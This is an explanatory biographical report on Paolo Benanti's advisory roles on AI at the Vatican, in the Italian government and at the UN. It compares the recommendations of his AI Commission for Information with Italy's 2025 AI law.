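Leo became pope in May 2025, and the press soon gave Benanti the same title under him. Kathpress called him Leo's AI adviser in September 2026, and Australia's ABC News did the same in October. The Kathpress report cites no appointment. It summarises another agency's summary of a newspaper interview, so the description may have come from any of the three outlets, or from habit.

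Other descriptions put the role in the past. Benanti "was an advisor to Pope Francis", according to the DLD conference page, and Tech Won't Save Us' *Will the Pope Be An Ally Against AI?*, a podcast page, uses almost the same words. This is weak evidence that his advisory work has ended, because the past tense would be correct for Francis whether or not Benanti advises Leo, and short biographies are often copied from one another.

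Leo is not known to have formally appointed Benanti to any post, but Francis made him a consultor to the Dicastery for Culture and Education for a term that lasts until 2028. The heads and members of dicasteries lose their posts when a pope dies, but the rule does not mention consultors, so Benanti is still a consultor unless he has resigned or Leo has removed him.

On 3 May 2026, Leo approved a commission to bring together the Vatican bodies that deal with AI (Holy See Press Office, *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi*, 2026). Four dicasteries and three academies sent representatives to its first meeting on 17 June (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time*, 2026). These bodies included the Dicastery for Culture and Education and the Academy for Life, the two with which Benanti has had the closest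 ties. There is no known evidence that he represents either.

In April 2026, Brockhaus reported in *Pope Leo names Father Andrea Ciucci chancellor of Pontifical Academy for Life* that Leo had promoted Ciucci, a former colleague of Benanti's who had coordinated the Academy's secretariat since 2016. Ciucci is also general secretary of the RenAIssance Foundation. His promotion may be good news for the Rome Call, but it doesn't indicate Benanti's own status.

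The most important Vatican text on AI so far is Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching. One chapter covers truth, work and freedom, with sections on democracy, schools and unemployment. The encyclical is dated 15 May, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the conditions of industrial workers. Leo XIV presented it in the Vatican's Synod Hall on 25 May (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed*, 2026).

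The speakers included two cardinals, the theologians Anna Rowlands and Leocadie Lushombo, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Benanti is not named in *Magnifica humanitas is “a gift to the world,” says Professor Anna Rowlands*, an account from the bishops' conference of England and Wales (CBCEW). His absence does not show whether he helped with the text, since popes rarely name the people who work on their encyclicals.

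Benanti told Decode39 that the encyclical was the culmination of a journey that began with the Rome Call, and that he had contributed to that journey as the foundation's scientific director. He did not say that he had worked on the encyclical, and no known evidence shows that he did.

He has, however, become one of its public interpreters. In the same interview he said that the Catholic principle that the earth's goods are meant for everyone also applies to data and digital platforms, so a few private owners should not treat them as exclusively theirs. He also argued that Leo has a harder task than Francis had with climate change, because people can feel a hotter summer but may find an algorithm that steers them merely convenient. He said that companies and governments were already deploying AI in a "structurally irreversible" way, but also that Leo had spoken while there was still time to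 direct the process. Presumably he meant that AI will remain in use but its owners' power over it can still change.

In June 2026 Benanti recommended the encyclical to scientists in an opinion article for *Nature*, calling it a diagnosis of "who governs AI and on whose behalf". Zeale, a Catholic news site, reported on the article and described him as an adviser to the Vatican on AI. This description is safer than "the pope's AI adviser" because his post as a consultor supports it and it implies nothing about how often he speaks to Leo.

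## Work for the Italian government and the United Nations

Benanti has mostly served the Italian government as he has the Vatican, as one expert on an advisory panel. The exception is the AI Commission for Information, which he has chaired since January 2024. It studies AI in journalism and publishing.

### Early work for the state

According to the DLD conference, Benanti "served as a member of Italy's Artificial Intelligence Task Force", but DLD gives no agency or year. The description best fits a task force that the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), which helps public offices to go digital, set up in 2017. AgID chose a coordinating group of 30 people from universities, companies and international organisations, and invited a wider community to contribute ideas. The task force produced a white paper on AI in public services, *Libro Bianco sull'Intelligenza Artificiale al servizio del cittadino*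 (2018). Benanti is not named among the 30 coordinators, so he probably had a smaller role.

The other candidate is a group of 30 experts that the Ministry of Economic Development appointed in late 2018. They drafted a national strategy, *Proposte per una Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2019), under the heading "towards the RenAIssance". The Vatican's RenAIssance Foundation later used the same pun, which suggests a link with Benanti but does not prove it. But the ministry called this body a group of experts, while AgID called its own a task force.

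Before examining group theses at the defence ministry's Centre for Higher Defence Studies, Benanti filed a form with the ministry, *Dichiarazione ai sensi del D.lgs 14 marzo 2013, n. 33* (2022). In it he declared two consulting jobs, one for Sogei, the state's IT company, in 2021–2022 and one for Confesercenti, a trade association of small businesses, in 2022. He declared no conflict of interest.

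In October 2023 the government formed a committee to write a new national AI strategy. The committee reported to Alessio Butti, the undersecretary (junior minister) for innovation. AgID's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023) lists Benanti among its thirteen members and describes him as Pope Francis's adviser on AI. The committee drafted the strategy for 2024–2026, which the government published in July 2024.

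### Chairing the AI Commission for Information

The government created the commission in 2023 within the prime minister's office, in the department of Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary for information and publishing. Barachini wanted advice on how to protect copyright, keep journalism original and keep editors responsible for what they publish. The press called it the "Algorithms Commission", which made its job sound much wider than it was.

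Its first chairman was Giuliano Amato, a former prime minister and former president of the Constitutional Court. He was 85, and Fox News reported that an opposition member of parliament had called the choice a sign of "dinosaur-ocracy". Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni was reportedly irritated because nobody had told her about the appointment. In early January 2024 she said at a press conference that it had not been her idea. Amato resigned on 5 January. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Algoritmi* (2024), he left because of Meloni's criticism, not over a technical matter. He had also just warned publicly that Italian democracy could end up like Hungary's and Poland's.

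Barachini named Benanti as the new chairman the same day. Barachini said he had come to know Benanti's "competence and balance" over months of work (ANSA, *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission*, 2024). The government was therefore promoting someone already involved, which probably explains how it could replace Amato within hours.

L'Indipendente mainly criticized the commission itself, because the government did not have to listen to it and Butti's committee was working on much the same questions. Butti and Barachini also came from different parties in the governing coalition, and Benanti now served both. The newspaper wondered whether he would bring the two groups into line, which would make one of them redundant, or end up like the servant of two masters in Goldoni's comedy.

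*La fabbrica (AI) di San Pietro*, a 2024 Fortune Italia interview reposted by the website Creatori di Futuro, mentions discussions between the two undersecretaries' departments over the AI bill, particularly on copyright, so their work did overlap. When the interviewer asked how he managed to sit on so many commissions, Benanti laughed and compared himself to a spinning top, which falls over if it stops. His answer addressed his workload more than any divided loyalties, but there is no sign that he favoured one undersecretary over the other.

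Less than two weeks after his appointment, Benanti explained his commission's work to the parliamentary committee that oversees RAI, the state broadcaster. According to the transcript, *Audizione del Presidente del Comitato per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), he first said that some companies might try to do without journalists altogether, and then that publishers can employ journalists only if their businesses survive. He added that the big technology platforms select and distribute news much as an editor does, but the law does not treat them as publishers. He told the members that his commission claimed only to offer politicians a picture of the situation and a set of options.

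### The report of March 2024

Benanti signed the commission's report, *Relazione sull'attività svolta*, on 25 March 2024. Between November and January the commission had heard from newspaper publishers, the journalists' union, the journalists' professional order, Google, Meta, Microsoft and one individual journalist. Much of this testimony came before he became chairman. The members saw some benefits in AI, such as relieving reporters of routine work, but most of their recommendations concern protecting publishers and readers.

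The boldest proposal was a legal duty for AI developers to keep an up-to-date register of the copyrighted news they use for training. The EU's AI Act, then close to adoption, already required a public summary of training data. But a newspaper editor who suspected that a company had trained a chatbot on her articles might learn from the summary only that it had used a huge archive of web pages. A register would let her check whether her newspaper was included.

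The commission also wanted a standard phrase, similar to "all rights reserved", that publishers could use to forbid training on their work. It did not want every publisher to refuse, since that would make the models worse. It reasoned that a publisher who can refuse can also ask for money, and it recommended template contracts and collective licences to help a market for training rights develop.

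To fight disinformation, the commission proposed that journalists digitally sign their work. Software computes a short fingerprint of the article, and the journalist signs it with a private key. If anyone later changes a word, the fingerprint no longer matches. A time stamp on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, shows that the article existed at a given time. The commission had its own report time-stamped in this way by a research centre at the Politecnico di Milano.

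At the hearing Benanti compared such a mark to the padlock that a browser shows beside a web address. A padlock means that the connection is secure, but a fraudulent site can have one too. Similarly, a signature proves who signed an article and when, but a journalist can sign text that a chatbot wrote. The signature still gives readers a named person to hold responsible, which was part of what Benanti wanted.

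The commission thought none of this would work without a national AI authority or agency. It urged the government to create one before the AI Act required it, and insisted that it have strong scientific expertise. The commission was more cautious about making AI companies pay publishers "fair compensation", as Italian law already required of online services that use news articles. The EU's Court of Justice had yet to decide whether that law was valid, and it is technically difficult to trace a chatbot's answer to particular articles.

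Turrini (2024), a lawyer and journalist writing in the Catholic publication Settimana News, "expected more". She objected that the commission had not heard from small and medium-sized firms. She pointed out that the right to opt out of training already existed in a 2019 EU directive, and that licences had existed for much longer. She added that it was unclear whether the register would contain whole articles or only a list of them, and that by the time an author found her work there, the company would already have trained its model.

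Most of Turrini's criticism is fair, particularly her point about timing. But she goes too far when she concludes that the report contains nothing beyond existing law and the AI Act, because neither required such a detailed register. Even a late discovery could help a publisher claim payment or sue a company.

Benanti is not known to have answered Turrini directly. In the Fortune Italia interview shortly afterwards, he called a commission's work "pre-political", meaning that it analyses what is happening and politicians then decide. In a talk that spring, *Il giornalismo di fronte alle sfide dell'AI*, he described the report as a first, interim one and said the commission had more hearings planned. On that view, Turrini was judging a first draft, but no later report is known, so her criticism still stands.

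### What reached the law of 2025

The cabinet approved an AI bill on 23 April 2024, a month after Benanti signed the report. Fortune Italia described the bill as based on the work of both government bodies he belonged to. Undersecretary Barachini told Adnkronos in October 2024 that the government had put the commission's report into the bill, and he mentioned copyright, the labelling of AI content and a new crime covering deepfakes. Undersecretary Butti told Marcello Astorri in the interview *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale* that much of his strategy committee's work had also gone into the bill.

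The Senate gave the law final approval on 17 September 2025, by 77 votes to 55 with two abstentions, according to the newspaper article *Intelligenza artificiale, sì alla legge. C'è un miliardo*. Comparing the law with the commission's recommendations gives a more modest picture than Barachini's.

| Recommendation in March 2024 | Law of September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Register of copyrighted news used for training | Left out |
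| Easier opt-out for publishers | Existing opt-out confirmed, with no standard wording |
| Marks to distinguish human from machine-made content | Labels for AI content in the 2024 bill, but not in the final law |
| A national AI authority or agency | Two existing agencies share the job |

The labels would have applied to television, radio and streaming services, with a similar duty for social media. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, discusses the formal opinion that the European Commission sent Italy in November 2024 about this article and others. The most likely reason parliament dropped the article is that the AI Act has its own labelling rules, and a national version risked conflicting with them.

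Barachini was proudest of the deepfake offence. When the law passed, he told AGI that recent events had made the offence more necessary than ever. The commission had asked platforms to adopt policies against manipulated text, audio and video before elections, a much milder measure, and its main recommendations did not include a new crime. The commission probably helped put copyright and disinformation on the government's agenda, but its most original proposal did not become law.

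### The UN advisory body

On 26 October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed Benanti to the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The Pontifical Gregorian University described it as a group of 38 experts who were to make recommendations before a UN summit in September 2024. Benanti was the only Italian member. The group worked on how countries might govern AI together but had no power to make rules.

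They published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. They had looked at seven major international agreements and initiatives on AI outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of them. Their main recommendations were:

- a scientific panel to assess what AI can do and what risks it carries
- a regular policy dialogue between governments
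- an exchange where standards bodies can compare technical standards
- a network for training people in poorer countries, with a global fund to give them access to computing power and data
- common principles for the use of training data
- a small AI office within the UN to coordinate the work.

The members considered an international agency with enforcement powers but did not recommend creating one yet. Benanti's position has since become stricter, as the 2025 appeal for an enforceable treaty shows. The UN report is therefore not a summary of what he wants now, nor is the appeal UN policy.

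Within days, governments adopted part of the plan, including the scientific panel and the dialogue, in the Global Digital Compact at the September summit. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts and scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. These proposals were less demanding and less contentious than the others, since a panel that assesses evidence binds nobody. Benanti's seat on the advisory body did not entitle him to a seat on the new panel.

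Benanti gave his own account of the UN work in his 2024 talk on journalism. He said that his African colleagues were capable and well disposed towards AI but that their countries lacked the infrastructure. This is close to the reasoning behind the global fund, though it does not show that he proposed the fund. He also argued that calling something a common good achieves little if a few companies control access to it, and gave the internet as an example. He was worried about AI for the same reason, because it depends more on large data centres than on people's phones.

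Benanti thought the real bottleneck was computing power, which he said belonged to the United States alone. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but the machines that print the most advanced ones come from ASML, a Dutch company. Europe therefore has more bargaining power than he suggested, even if it makes few such chips.

### Posts in late 2026

Benanti's clearest current government post is on the committee updating the national AI strategy for 2026–2028. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2026), the prime minister's office, appointed him and twelve others by decree on 6 May. Five of the thirteen, including Benanti, had served on the 2023 committee. Members receive no pay or expenses and must keep their discussions secret, so his influence here will be as hard to trace as it is at the Vatican. The committee may work until 31 January 2027, and Butti can revive it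 after that.

The decree lists Benanti under the Gregorian, which he had left the year before. The decree may reuse the 2023 list. The mistake does not affect the appointment.

No decree of renewal is known for the AI Commission for Information. Rauti (2026), in *Le discipline STEM nella Difesa*, the proceedings of a defence ministry conference in Venice, names Benanti as the commission's president on 4 February 2026. A Berkley Center profile also names him as president, and it dates from 2025 or later because it mentions his move to Luiss. He was very probably still president in early 2026. No announcement of a successor is known, but there is no firm evidence for the months since.

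His UN post ended when the advisory body finished its work with the 2024 report. In 2026, an outdated biography from Festival Economia still listed him as the only Italian member of the UN's AI committee.
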